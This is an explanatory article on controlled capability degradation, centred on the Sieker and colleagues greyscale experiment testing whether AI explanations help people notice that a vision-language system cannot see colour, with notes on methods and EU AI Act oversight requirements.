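# Removing an ability from an AI system to test whether people notice: the greyscale experiment and related methods

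## Why would researchers weaken an AI system on purpose?

Controlled capability degradation is a way to test how well people understand an AI system. Researchers remove or weaken one known ability, usually by altering the system's input, without telling the people who judge the system. They then check whether those people's beliefs about the system reflect the change.

Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, weakened an AI system by removing the colour from its images. A participant in their experiment might see a colour photograph of grass and trees, the question "What season is it?" and the system's answer. The system, which had received the same photograph in grey, answered "fall", though it answered "summer" when given the colour version. The participant, who did not know about the switch, rated how well the system recognised colours, shapes and materials,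 and whether it understood the scene as a whole. The researchers compare this to a camera breaking after a system is put into use, so that a system trained on colour images receives damaged ones.

The task here is visual question answering, in which a system receives an image and a question about it and returns an answer. For example, given a photograph of a sofa and the question "How many dogs are there?", it might answer "two". The task suits the purpose because people find the questions easy and can judge the answers without knowing how the system works. The abilities involved are also fairly easy to tell apart, such as seeing that an object is red and seeing that it is a cube.

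Real AI systems already have plenty of faults, but nobody has a full list of them. That is why researchers might break a working system on purpose to study what people make of it, even though this looks roundabout.

### The missing answer key

Suppose a participant reads twenty answers from an unaltered system and concludes that it cannot tell metal from rubber. The researchers can check each answer against the pictures, but they usually cannot check her conclusion, because a wrong answer about a metal cube could have several causes. The system might have misjudged the material, missed a second cube behind a sphere, or mishandled the word "more" in the question.

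Sieker and colleagues point out that even developers struggle to isolate one ability of a modern AI system and establish its limits, because the system's complex tasks draw on many interdependent abilities at once. The usual evaluations help little, because most of them report overall performance as a single figure, such as accuracy. A score of 80 per cent doesn't show why the system failed on the other 20 per cent of questions. If two participants disagree about the reasons, researchers have no way to tell which of them understands the system better.

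A planted defect is a fault that researchers put into an AI system or its output on purpose. It gives them something they would otherwise lack, a known correct answer for scoring people's judgements, which is called ground truth. If they removed colour, for example, "it can't see colour" is correct and "it can't see shapes" is wrong, provided that the alteration did remove colour and left shape alone.

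Researchers who remove an ability know only about the weakness they created. A system that receives grey images keeps any other weaknesses it had, which the researchers have not identified. A participant who rates it lower at recognising shapes may therefore have noticed a real weakness. Sieker and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using only questions that a system answered correctly from the colour image and incorrectly from the grey one, so that they could trace the error to the missing colour.

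Much of the earlier research tested whether people trust an AI system's output when they should. For that, researchers need to know the right answer to the task, but not what the system is able to do. Sieker and colleagues discuss a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people classified text and answered questions with an AI system's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether right or wrong. A second 2021 study, by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, found that visual explanations did not let people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Experiments like these don't measure what people think the system is able to do.

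A mental model, as psychologists and designers use the term, is a person's working idea of what a system can and cannot do. A driver has a mental model of her car's lane-keeping whether she believes that it fails in snow or believes, wrongly, that it works in any weather. The first model is better because it matches the car more closely.

When a system has a fault, people can detect it or diagnose it. Detection is noticing that something is wrong ("that photograph wasn't taken in autumn"), and diagnosis is naming the missing ability ("it can't see colour"). Someone who has only detected an error knows to reject that answer, but someone who has diagnosed the fault can also predict later errors. They will distrust the system on ripe fruit and traffic lights but still let it count chairs.

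### What explanations should add

To help people move from detecting a problem to diagnosing it, the standard proposal is to have the system explain itself. An explanation here is the sentence a system gives as the reason for its answer. For the answer "summer", the reason was that the grass is green and the trees are casting shadows. The field of explainable AI works on producing such reasons, and a recital of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation mentions a right to obtain an explanation of an automated decision.

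It is reasonable to hope that explanations let users see a system's limits. A participant who sees only the answer "fall" can tell that something failed, but not much about what. An explanation shows part of how the system reached its answer, so a fault in colour vision should appear there, perhaps as wrong colour names or a suspicious absence of colour words. Sieker and colleagues therefore expected participants who saw explanations to rate the systems given greyscale images lower on colour, while their ratings of the other abilities stayed more stable.

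All of this depends on explanations being faithful, which they may not be. Sieker and colleagues take the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations from a 2020 paper by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. The season question shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. With the grey photograph, the system's reason for "fall" was that the trees are green and the grass is dry. A person looking at the colour photograph can see that the trees are green, but the remark cannot be a faithful report of colour in the system's input, because the input had none. A reason that mentioned only shadows could have been faithful, since shadows remain visible in grey.

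An explanation that is plausible but not faithful may do more harm than no explanation, because it gives people false information about how the system works. The greyscale experiment supports this concern. Explanations raised people's ratings of the systems, including for colour recognition, instead of exposing the fault.

### Why overseers need to know a system's limits

A faulty mental model is harmless for someone playing with a picture quiz, but it matters more for an overseer, someone who judges an AI system's output and must catch its faults. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems in its high-risk class. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists exam scoring, CV-sorting software, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples.

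Article 14 requires providers to supply a high-risk system so that overseers can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of it and monitor its operation, including for anomalies and malfunctions. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, override it, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

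How much this demands is open to argument. Article 14 says that overseers "are enabled" to understand the system, so on a narrow reading a provider has done its part once it supplies a good manual, whether or not anybody learns from it. But the article's first paragraph also requires that people can oversee the system effectively. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), an analysis of the ways people take part in running AI systems, emphasizes the word "effectively" and takes it to require more than a person's presence. It contrasts Article 14 with the older data protection rule against decisions based solely on automated processing, which a company can satisfy on paper by having an employee approve the output without checking it.

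Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the clearest explanation of why understanding belongs in the requirement. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they argue that an overseer can reliably reduce risk only if they have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job. The second condition, which they call epistemic access, covers what the system is doing, what state it is in, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. Without this knowledge, a stop button is of little use because the overseer doesn't know when to press it. But an overseer can be ignorant of a great deal about a system and still know enough to prevent the harm in question.

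*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to work. The first two roughly match the distinction between diagnosis and detection. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, and doing so in time probably requires some idea of where that limit is. In error detection, the person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the most demanding, the person and system together do better than either would alone. The paper also warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

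Article 14 does not apply yet. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Systems already on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

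The technical standards were late, which was one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, so the standards will largely determine what counts as compliance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

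### Checklists or tests?

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect the way an inspector establishes that an overseer understands a system's limitations to fall somewhere between two extremes.

Methods for checking human oversight range widely, and the checklist is at one end. An auditor records whether the overseer has been trained on the system's capacities and limitations and warned about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are inexpensive and familiar from other product rules, but an overseer can meet every item and still miss the system's faults. The list also has no natural end, since one could keep adding items on things like the overseer's skills or the length of a shift.

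Oversight can also be tested empirically. Overseers monitor a system for a set period, and the testers record whether they notice erroneous outputs, step in when they should and override the right decisions. This gives evidence about oversight itself, but it takes specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction to design the study and interpret the results. A finding from a hospital may not carry over to a bank, and nobody has settled whether to repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist and adding an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear result. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and a company could justify it afterwards as the best one possible.

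Practical guidance so far relies mostly on checklists. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the clause on capacities and limitations into questions for companies, such as whether overseers have received documentation or training and how they learn of anomalies. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) translate the Act's requirements into two kinds of verification activity: controls, which check processes and safeguards, and tests, which measure behaviour. All seven of their activities for human oversight are controls. Under technical robustness, they list a test in which engineers inject faults into a system to see whether it copes. Planting faults is thus an accepted way to test the system, but the scheme includes no comparable test for the person overseeing it.

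The draft European standard on oversight may change this slightly. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the edition from Germany's standards institute, DIN, has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias" alongside clauses on awareness and training material. No heading refers to a test of whether overseers understand a system's limitations. DIN accepted public comments on the draft until 7 October 2026.

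It is hard to test whether overseers understand an AI system's limitations without a list of those limitations to check their answers against. Langer and colleagues name the lack of a clear ground truth as an obstacle to testing, mainly for fairness, where several definitions compete and no system can satisfy all of them at once. They add that an overseer's understanding of limitations is psychological and hard to measure. Controlled capability degradation could get around part of this problem. Testers cannot list everything that a CV-sorting system gets wrong, but they could withhold one section of every CV from it and see whether the recruiters work out what it is missing. Sieker and colleagues did not design their experiment for this use, and their participants were paid online raters with no training as overseers, so it provides little evidence about how professionals would score.

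A regulator could not work out where to set the pass mark from a planted defect. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* attributes the difficulty of Article 14 to setting thresholds for effectiveness when there is no ground truth for "safe enough". If 40 out of 100 recruiters named the missing section, the testers would know that figure with some confidence, but someone would still have to decide whether 40 is enough.

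## How is one ability removed, and how can researchers check that only that one is gone?

In a test like the greyscale experiment, researchers choose an ability, alter the system's input so that the system can no longer use that ability, confirm the loss, select the questions that participants will see, and hide the alteration from them. Psychologists call the confirmation step a manipulation check. Here it has to show that the alteration removed the intended ability and no others.

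### Choosing the ability

The ability should be one that researchers can remove by changing the input without disturbing much else. Sieker and colleagues chose colour because it was the easiest to control of the abilities their participants rated. A computer can strip the colour from a picture in one operation and leave the objects' positions and outlines unchanged. No similar operation removes shape. Researchers can change an object's size, but this may also change how a system describes where things are, so a participant who blamed the system's understanding of the scene would be partly right.

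Blurring or withholding a picture lowers accuracy far more. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared several alterations on the same 42,078 questions from twelve benchmarks, using three open models that take images and text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Original image | Greyscale | Strongest blur | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
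| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 65.0 | 61.1 | 37.2 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 68.1 | 63.7 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6, 7 billion parameters | 54.7 | 51.8 | 34.8 | 34.2 |

At the strongest blur, nobody could make out the outlines of objects, and the models did about as well as they did with no picture at all. Blur that strong removes shapes, writing and faces together, so a participant has no single missing ability to name. Greyscale lowered scores by only three to four points. This suggests that the defect is narrow, but also means that most benchmark questions can't be used to detect it, because they don't depend on colour.

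Blacking out or cropping part of a picture hides part of the input rather than removing an ability. A system that receives only the right half of a photograph can still recognise colours and shapes in that half. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that a LLaVA model's accuracy on 300 yes-or-no questions fell from 94 per cent to 88 per cent with roughly half of each image blacked out, and to 78 per cent with three quarters blacked out. With no image it fell to 50 per cent, because the model answered "no" every time. Hiding part of the input can still make a good test if the overseer's job is to notice missing information, such as a withheld section of a CV.

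### Turning colour into grey

A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. To make a grey version, software replaces the three numbers with one, a weighted sum that approximates how bright the colour looks to a person:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

Green has the largest weight because human eyes are most sensitive to it. Pillow, a widely used image library, applies this formula by default, according to pc-pillow's *Image convert*. Take a pure red pixel (255, 0, 0) and a medium green one (0, 130, 0):

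- Red: 0.299 × 255 = 76.2, which rounds to 76.
- Green: 0.587 × 130 = 76.3, which also rounds to 76.

The two pixels are now identical, and no system can tell from them which was red.

*RGB to grayscale*, the documentation for another common library, scikit-image, gives different weights: 0.2125, 0.7154 and 0.0721. With these weights, the same red becomes 54 and the same green becomes 93, so the green object is visibly lighter. Both sets come from published broadcasting standards, which Imatest, a company that makes image-testing software, lists side by side. Sieker and colleagues published their code but do not name their formula in the paper. The choice of weights matters most for the computer-generated scenes in their experiment, which contain plain objects in solid colours, because it determines which colours the system could still tell apart by brightness.

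Both formulas preserve some colour differences as differences in brightness. The first turns pure yellow into 226, which is nearly white, and pure blue into 29, which is nearly black. A system could therefore guess colours better than chance by treating light objects as yellow and dark ones as blue. Researchers can reduce this clue with histogram equalisation, which spreads the grey levels in each picture about evenly across the whole range.

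Researchers could also remove colour earlier, by training a system on grey images from the start. Sieker and colleagues, who removed it only at run time, suggest that participants might find a defect from training harder to identify. One reason to expect this is that a system trained on grey pictures and ordinary human explanations would have learned to name plausible colours that it never saw. A practical advantage of altering the input at run time is that researchers can give one unchanged system both versions of a picture and compare the answers. Training produces two different systems, whose answers may differ for reasons unrelated to colour.

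### Confirming that the colour is gone

Removing colour from the picture doesn't stop a system from naming colours correctly, because it can still recognise a grey banana as a banana and infer that it is probably yellow.

Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, found a way to separate seeing a colour from knowing an object's typical colour. They collected pictures of 708 kinds of object, each with one typical colour out of ten. They ran the pictures through vision encoders, which turn images into numbers, and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict the typical colour from those numbers. They tested the probe on kinds of object that were not in its training data. For one mid-sized encoder, DINOv2-B, the probe was right 77.0 per cent of the time with colour pictures, 48.6 per cent with grey ones and 43.8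 per cent with grey ones after histogram equalisation. Always choosing the most common colour would have been right 14 per cent of the time.

On its own, this result could mean that the conversion had failed to remove the colour. To check, the researchers also converted a set of recoloured pictures to grey, in which a strawberry might have been blue. A probe for the altered colour did little better than always guessing the most common one. A probe for the object's typical colour did well above that level, and about as well as it did on grey versions of the original pictures. The conversion had therefore removed the colour in the picture but left the encoder's association between objects and their usual colours.

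In the greyscale experiment, "it can't see colour" is still the correct diagnosis, but participants will find it harder to reach because the system will often be right about the colour of bananas and grass. The computer-generated scenes are a better test in this respect because a cube has no usual colour, though a question that mentions "large yellow shiny objects" still gives the colour away.

Larger systems may also guess better. Chen and colleagues compared four sizes of DINOv2, from 22 million to 1.1 billion parameters, and found that the probe's accuracy on equalised grey pictures rose with each increase in size, from 41.8 to 48.0 per cent. A larger system may therefore show fewer signs of the same defect.

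A probe shows what information is present inside a system, not whether the system uses it. Zhou and colleagues found a wide gap between the two when they tested models on doctored pictures, such as an ostrich with three legs. The smaller Qwen model usually gave the familiar number of legs. In about half of those cases, a probe on one of the model's middle layers gave the correct number a probability above 50 per cent. So a manipulation check should also include the system's answers. The simplest way is to ask the system about the colours of objects that have no usual colour and see whether its accuracy falls to chance.

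### How narrow is the loss?

Researchers also need to check that the abilities they meant to leave alone are intact. One rough way is to measure how much a system's internal representation of a picture changes when the picture loses its colour. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) reports this measurement for CLIP, the vision encoder in two of the three systems that Sieker and colleagues used. On a scale where 1 means that two representations point in exactly the same direction, a picture and its grey copy scored about 0.90 on average. Most of what CLIP represents evidently doesn't depend on colour, but researchers can't tell from this average whether only the colour information changed.

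Turning pictures grey probably affects more than the ability to see colour. Chen and colleagues found that their probes also became worse at identifying objects in grey pictures, though they remained accurate enough for the study. People have the same difficulty telling a lemon from a lime in a black-and-white photograph.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of how greyscale affects answers. They put *ColorBench*, a set of questions about colour, to 32 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They converted the pictures for ten of the eleven tasks to grey, kept the questions the same, and calculated the share of its original accuracy that each model lost. The models lost a good deal on most tasks, as expected. Most models improved on two tasks, because colour is misleading in both. One asks about optical illusions that involve colour, and the other asks models to find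 or count camouflaged things, such as seahorses among plants of the same colour.

Two more tasks involved counting the colours in a picture and reading a number hidden in coloured dots, as in a test for colour blindness. In greyscale, about half of the models improved on these tasks and half got worse. Liang and colleagues suggest that colour may matter less there than one would expect. Another explanation is that most of the models could barely do the tasks even in colour. On each task, most scored below about 30 per cent, which is close to guessing on questions with three to six options, so their scores could rise or fall by chance.

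*ColorBench* also tests whether recolouring a picture affects answers that do not depend on colour. It uses 493 pictures with such questions, each shown in its original form and in nine recoloured versions. GPT-4o was right on all ten versions for only 46.2 per cent of the pictures, while the best model managed 86.2 per cent. These scores overstate the effect of recolouring, because a picture that the model got wrong in its original form also counts as a failure. Even so, researchers can't assume that changing the colours leaves other answers unaffected, and the effect varies so much between models that they need to check the particular system they plan to use.

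Recognising materials is the ability most likely to suffer alongside colour. A shiny metal ball keeps its highlights in grey, but rust, copper and wood are identified partly by their colour. Sieker and colleagues report no separate test of how well their systems recognised shapes and materials in grey pictures. Their computer-generated scenes would have made one fairly easy, because the program that draws each scene records the colour, shape and material of every object. Researchers could ask questions that involve only one of these properties and compare accuracy on the colour and grey versions. For example, accuracy might fall from 95 to 30 per cent on colour and from 95 to 80 on material, but stay at 95 on shape. A participant who rated the system lower on material would then be partly right, and the scoring should allow for that.

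The wording of the questions causes a problem that no greyscale conversion formula can fix. One question asks how many grey objects are made of the same material as the big red ball. In a greyscale picture, every object looks grey and nothing distinguishes the red ball from any other big ball. A system that recognises materials perfectly would still fail, and a participant could easily conclude that the system can't tell rubber from metal. Of the 64 questions about computer-generated scenes, 59 contained a colour term, so colour was often needed to work out which object the question was about.

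### Selecting the questions

Most questions can be answered without colour, so researchers have to find the ones that need it. Sieker and colleagues chose questions that the system answered correctly in colour but incorrectly in greyscale, which requires running every question twice. The table shows how this might work for 1,000 questions, using invented figures.

| | Right with the grey image | Wrong with the grey image |
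|---|---|---|
| **Right with the colour image** | 610 (colour made no difference) | 70 (kept) |
| **Wrong with the colour image** | 30 (colour misled the system, or it was lucky) | 290 (the system has some other weakness) |

The 290 questions that the system got wrong both times are the main reason for the rule, because those errors come from weaknesses that nobody planted. The 610 questions in the first cell would do less harm but waste participants' time, because correct answers show no sign of a fault.

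The invented figures are roughly realistic for general benchmarks. When Zhou and colleagues switched the larger Qwen model to grey pictures, 16.6 per cent of its answers changed and its accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points. The share of answers that went from right to wrong must therefore have been 4.4 points higher than the share that went from wrong to right, and the two shares can't have added up to more than 16.6 per cent. So between 4.4 and 10.5 per cent of the questions would have passed the rule. The share would be higher for a set of questions about colour.

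Some questions that pass the rule don't appear to be about colour. Only 3 of the 64 questions about photographs in the greyscale experiment mentioned a colour. The rest were more like "What season is it?", where the system needs colour to answer but the participant has to work out why. These questions are closer to how a fault would appear in ordinary use, and they make diagnosis harder.

The rule can also include errors with another cause. Some systems choose words partly at random, so their answers may change between two runs on the same picture. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by having their models always choose the most likely next word. An answer may also change because a system trained on colour photographs does worse on any unusual picture. Researchers could test for that by adding a little visual noise to the colour picture and discarding questions that the system then also gets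 wrong. Because the rule keeps only failures, every grey item that participants see contains a wrong answer, which makes the fault look more damaging than it would in normal use.

### Hiding the alteration from participants and from the system

To hide the change from participants, Sieker and colleagues always showed them the colour picture and told them only that they were assessing an AI system's ability to answer questions about images. The researchers gave each participant a mixture of systems, types of picture, and colour and grey items so that nobody would get used to one style of answer and become too sensitive to changes in it.

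The system's explanation may reveal the missing ability. If it mentions a black-and-white photograph while the participant is looking at green grass, the participant no longer has to infer that the system can't see colour. The systems in the greyscale experiment came from research on models built specifically to give explanations, and the researchers deliberately avoided general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Anyone repeating the study now would probably want to use a current general model, which can comment on anything it detects in a picture.

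There is little direct evidence on how often a model would reveal that a picture is grey. Chen and colleagues showed grey pictures to three open models and asked for the colour of the object in one word. The models gave the expected answer, "gray", for only 23, 15 and 17 per cent of the kinds of object. That suggests they would usually not have revealed that the pictures were grey. But all three are small and well behind today's leading models, and they had no room to remark on the photograph in a one-word answer. A system with image-analysis tools could identify a standard grey picture by calculation, since red, green and blue have equal values at every pixel. Liang and colleagues suggest that such tools may explain why OpenAI's o3 model beat people at estimating how much of a picture a colour covers.

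Researchers would get a fairer result by keeping the items in which the system mentions the missing colour, reporting how often this happens, and analysing those items separately. Such a remark is the kind of faithful explanation that the system ought to give. Discarding these items would leave only the explanations that concealed the fault, and so bias the result towards finding that explanations don't help. Instructing the system not to mention the lack of colour has the same drawback. Researchers would also have to decide beforehand whether "I can't tell from a black-and-white photo" counts as a wrong answer under the selection rule.

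Researchers can also change the colours instead of removing them. Liang and colleagues recoloured pictures by shifting every hue by the same amount around the colour wheel, so red might become green. Blue grass would look odd to a capable model, but a scene of plain cubes and balls would look normal. The system would then name the wrong colours with no sign of a problem, and the correct diagnosis would change from "it can't see colour" to "it mixes colours up".

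## What did the greyscale experiment do, and what did it find?

Sieker and colleagues at Bielefeld University and the Honda Research Institute Europe presented the greyscale experiment in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They wanted to know whether an AI system's explanations help people work out that the system can't see colour.

The researchers recruited 160 people and split them evenly into two groups. The answer-only group (Experiment A in the paper) saw a picture, a question and the system's answer. The explanation group (Experiment X) saw the same items plus the system's explanation. Both groups judged some items for which the system had received the full-colour image, called the colour condition here, and some for which it had received a grey copy, the greyscale condition. Because of how the researchers selected questions, the system's answers were all right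 in the colour condition and all wrong in the greyscale condition.

### Three small systems

The systems were small and already somewhat old in 2024. NLX-GPT, from 2022, connects the vision encoder CLIP to a compressed version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It writes its answer and its reason as one sentence in the form "the answer is ... because ...". Uni-NLX, from 2023, has the same design but learned from several collections of explanations. PJ-X, from 2018, has one part that produces the answer and another that then generates an explanation from the question, the image and that answer.

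All three systems had learned to produce explanations by imitating examples. Today's general models are far more capable, so the results are best read as evidence about systems of that kind and time. The researchers tried to include other systems that give explanations, but the code for some was missing or didn't run, and the developers couldn't supply outputs.

The pictures came from two collections. VQA-X contains photographs with open-ended questions, and its reference explanations range from simple descriptions to detailed reasoning. CLEVR-X contains computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects, and a program writes its reference explanations from a complete record of each scene, so they are always accurate. NLX-GPT answered questions about both collections, Uni-NLX only about the scenes, and PJ-X only about the photographs, because the researchers couldn't reproduce its published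 results on the scenes. Each of the four pairings of system and collection contributed 32 items, half in colour and half in greyscale, for a total of 128.

### What participants saw and rated

Each participant judged 32 items, and each item received judgements from 20 people in each group. This gave 2,560 judgements per group and 5,120 in total, counting one person's full set of ratings for one item as one judgement. The researchers recruited native English speakers with normal colour vision through the online platform Prolific and paid them £9 an hour.

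For each item, participants first said whether the answer was correct. They then rated five statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), or chose "I don't know": that the AI correctly recognises shapes, colours and materials (one statement for each), that it understands the general scene, and that it is competent overall. The explanation group also rated whether the explanation was consistent with the answer, consistent with the image, and fluent. The researchers looked for a low colour rating next to higher ratings for the other abilities, and did not require participants to name the fault.

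One published item shows the kind of explanation that the explanation group saw. The question was whether a computer-generated scene contained more large yellow shiny objects than metal things. Given the colour picture, NLX-GPT answered "no", with the explanation that there were no large yellow shiny things and there was a metal cylinder. Given the grey picture, it answered "yes", with the explanation that there was a large yellow shiny cylinder and there were two metal spheres and a metal cube.

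A participant in the answer-only group would see only the "yes". She could check it against the picture and find it wrong, but the error might come from colour, material or counting. In the explanation group, she could also look for the yellow cylinder. If the only large cylinder was another colour, she would have good evidence that the system could recognise a cylinder but had trouble with colour.

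A participant could also reasonably conclude from the same explanation that the system can't count. One yellow cylinder doesn't outnumber two spheres and a cube, so the reason contradicts the answer it is supposed to support.

### Five predictions

Sieker and colleagues expected the answer-only group to mark a failing system down on everything and the explanation group to mark it down mainly on colour. They turned this into five hypotheses.

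| Group | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | All ratings are lower in greyscale than in colour | Confirmed |
| Explanation | Colour and competence ratings are lower in greyscale, while the other ratings are more stable | Not confirmed: all ratings fell in a similar way |
| Answer-only | In greyscale, all abilities get similar ratings | Not confirmed: colour was rated slightly lower |
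| Explanation | In greyscale, colour gets lower ratings than the other abilities | Weak support |
| Both | In greyscale, explanations raise the competence rating but not the colour rating | Half confirmed: both rose |

The third prediction failed because the answer-only group did better than expected. These participants saw no explanations, yet they rated colour recognition significantly lower than shape recognition, material recognition and scene understanding. The differences were small, but they weaken the apparent success of the fourth prediction. The explanation group also rated colour lowest overall of the four abilities, which on its own would suggest that explanations helped. Because the answer-only group showed much the same pattern, the researchers concluded that explanations had not substantially improved participants' assessments.

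The clearest evidence in favour of explanations came from NLX-GPT on the computer-generated scenes, where the explanation group's median rating was 1 for colour and between 2 and 3 for the other abilities. On photographs, the same system's colour rating averaged 2.36, slightly above its ratings for materials (2.32) and the general scene (2.29).

### Explanations raised every rating of the failing systems

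The next table gives the mean ratings in the greyscale condition. In each cell, the first number comes from the answer-only group and the second from the explanation group.

| System and pictures | Colour | Shape | Material | Scene | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLX-GPT, scenes | 1.69 / 1.93 | 2.08 / 2.95 | 1.94 / 2.62 | 1.97 / 2.61 | 1.68 / 2.13 |
| Uni-NLX, scenes | 1.84 / 2.27 | 2.31 / 2.89 | 2.11 / 2.82 | 2.16 / 2.61 | 1.91 / 2.21 |
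| NLX-GPT, photographs | 1.73 / 2.36 | 2.23 / 2.70 | 1.71 / 2.32 | 1.87 / 2.29 | 1.64 / 1.96 |
| PJ-X, photographs | 1.71 / 2.25 | 2.08 / 2.53 | 1.74 / 2.32 | 1.83 / 2.23 | 1.60 / 1.88 |

All twenty mean ratings were higher with explanations. The colour ratings ranged from 1.69 to 1.84 without explanations and from 1.93 to 2.36 with them, although the systems had received no colour. The difference between the groups was highly significant for each of the five statements on a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether one set of ratings tends to rank above another.

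Some of these increases may be reasonable. An explanation that correctly mentions a cube is evidence that the system can recognise cubes, and participants who saw only "yes" didn't have that evidence. The researchers had expected ratings of overall competence to rise for this reason. Higher ratings for colour can't be justified this way, because when the image is greyscale, a correct colour word in the explanation can only come from a guess or from the wording of the question. A participant who takes it as evidence that the system can recognise colours has drawn a false conclusion.

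The paper calls this an "illusion of competence", but the effect was modest. Averaged over the four pairings, the competence rating was 1.71 without explanations and 2.05 with them, on a scale whose midpoint is 3. In the colour condition, the answer-only group averaged 4.48. Participants in both groups could therefore tell a failing system from a working one, though those who read explanations rated the failing one somewhat higher.

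Explanations also did not persuade people that wrong answers were right. In the greyscale condition, the answer-only group called the answer wrong in 88 per cent of judgements and correct in 8 per cent, compared with 90 and 7 per cent for the explanation group. These participants could see the picture, and most of the questions were easy for them.

They also noticed that the explanations were poor. In the greyscale condition, the median rating for consistency with the image was 1, the lowest possible, for every pairing. Mean ratings for consistency with the answer ranged from 2.20 for PJ-X to 3.26 for NLX-GPT on the scenes. So the typical participant in this group knew that the answer was wrong, saw that the explanation didn't match the image, and still rated the system's abilities higher than a participant who was shown no explanation.

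The fluency ratings suggest that participants' general impression of each item affected their individual ratings. Fluency concerns only how well a sentence reads, and the published greyscale explanations are as grammatical as the colour ones. Yet mean fluency was lower in the greyscale condition (3.27 to 3.46) than in the colour condition (3.85 to 4.54). If participants marked down the prose because the answer was wrong, they may have marked down shape and material for the same reason.

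### An automatic score missed the failure

Developers mostly evaluate explanation-giving systems with automatic scores, which are cheaper than human ratings. Sieker and colleagues tested one of these scores, BERTScore, on the same explanations. BERTScore uses a language model to turn the words of two texts into numbers, then measures how similar those numbers are. Here, it compared each system's explanation with the reference explanation in the collection.

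| System and pictures | Colour condition | Greyscale condition |
|---|---|---|
| NLX-GPT, scenes | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Uni-NLX, scenes | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| NLX-GPT, photographs | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| PJ-X, photographs | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The largest difference in BERTScore was 0.02. For the same items, human ratings of whether the explanation matched the image fell by 1.6 to 3.0 points on the five-point scale. A developer who relied on BERTScore would have seen almost no sign that the system had lost its colour vision.

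A score based on similarity gives a lot of credit for shared words, so it can rate contradictory explanations as similar. For example, "There is a large yellow shiny cylinder" and "there are no large yellow shiny things" share most of their words. The CLEVR-X explanations are especially alike because a program builds them from a few patterns.

The researchers also checked whether explanations with higher BERTScores got higher human ratings. For the computer-generated scenes, BERTScore didn't correlate significantly with any of the eight ratings. For photographs, the correlations were weak, between 0.20 and 0.30, and about the same for colour, shape, material and fluency, so the score couldn't be used to tell which ability was missing.

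Based on these results and the ratings, the researchers recommended that developers of explainable AI put faithfulness ahead of plausibility and test explanations on people in detail instead of relying on benchmarks. They found the result especially noteworthy because the missing colour was a defect that users should spot easily, and they asked how effective explanations can be in applications that involve more complex reasoning.

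### Do explanations raise perceived competence regardless of performance?

According to the abstract, explanations generally increase how competent people think the system is, "regardless of its actual performance". This could mean that ratings rise even when the system is failing, which the greyscale results support. A stronger reading is that ratings rise whether the system is doing well or badly. The colour condition, in which every answer was right, tests this reading, and the table gives the mean competence ratings for that condition.

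| System and pictures | Answer-only group | Explanation group | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLX-GPT, scenes | 4.47 | 4.52 | +0.05 |
| Uni-NLX, scenes | 4.28 | 4.56 | +0.28 |
| NLX-GPT, photographs | 4.66 | 4.38 | −0.28 |
| PJ-X, photographs | 4.50 | 3.71 | −0.79 |
| Average of the four | 4.48 | 4.29 | −0.19 |

Explanations lowered the average rating, mostly because of PJ-X, whose ratings for colour, shape, material and scene also dropped by 0.4 to 0.7 points. Without PJ-X, the average barely changes, from 4.47 to 4.49. Sieker and colleagues noticed the drop and concluded that PJ-X's explanations were worse than the others, perhaps because it generates the answer and the explanation separately. Participants also judged PJ-X's explanations to be worse, rating them 3.56 for consistency with the answer even in the colour condition, while the other pairings scored at least 4.42.

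The paper's appendix nevertheless treats the colour condition as further support for the stronger claim. The two groups differed significantly on competence (p = 0.00003) but on none of the four abilities, and the researchers take this as a sign that explanations improve perceived competence whether or not the answers are correct. But a p-value shows only that a difference is unlikely to be chance, and the mean competence ratings were lower overall with explanations.

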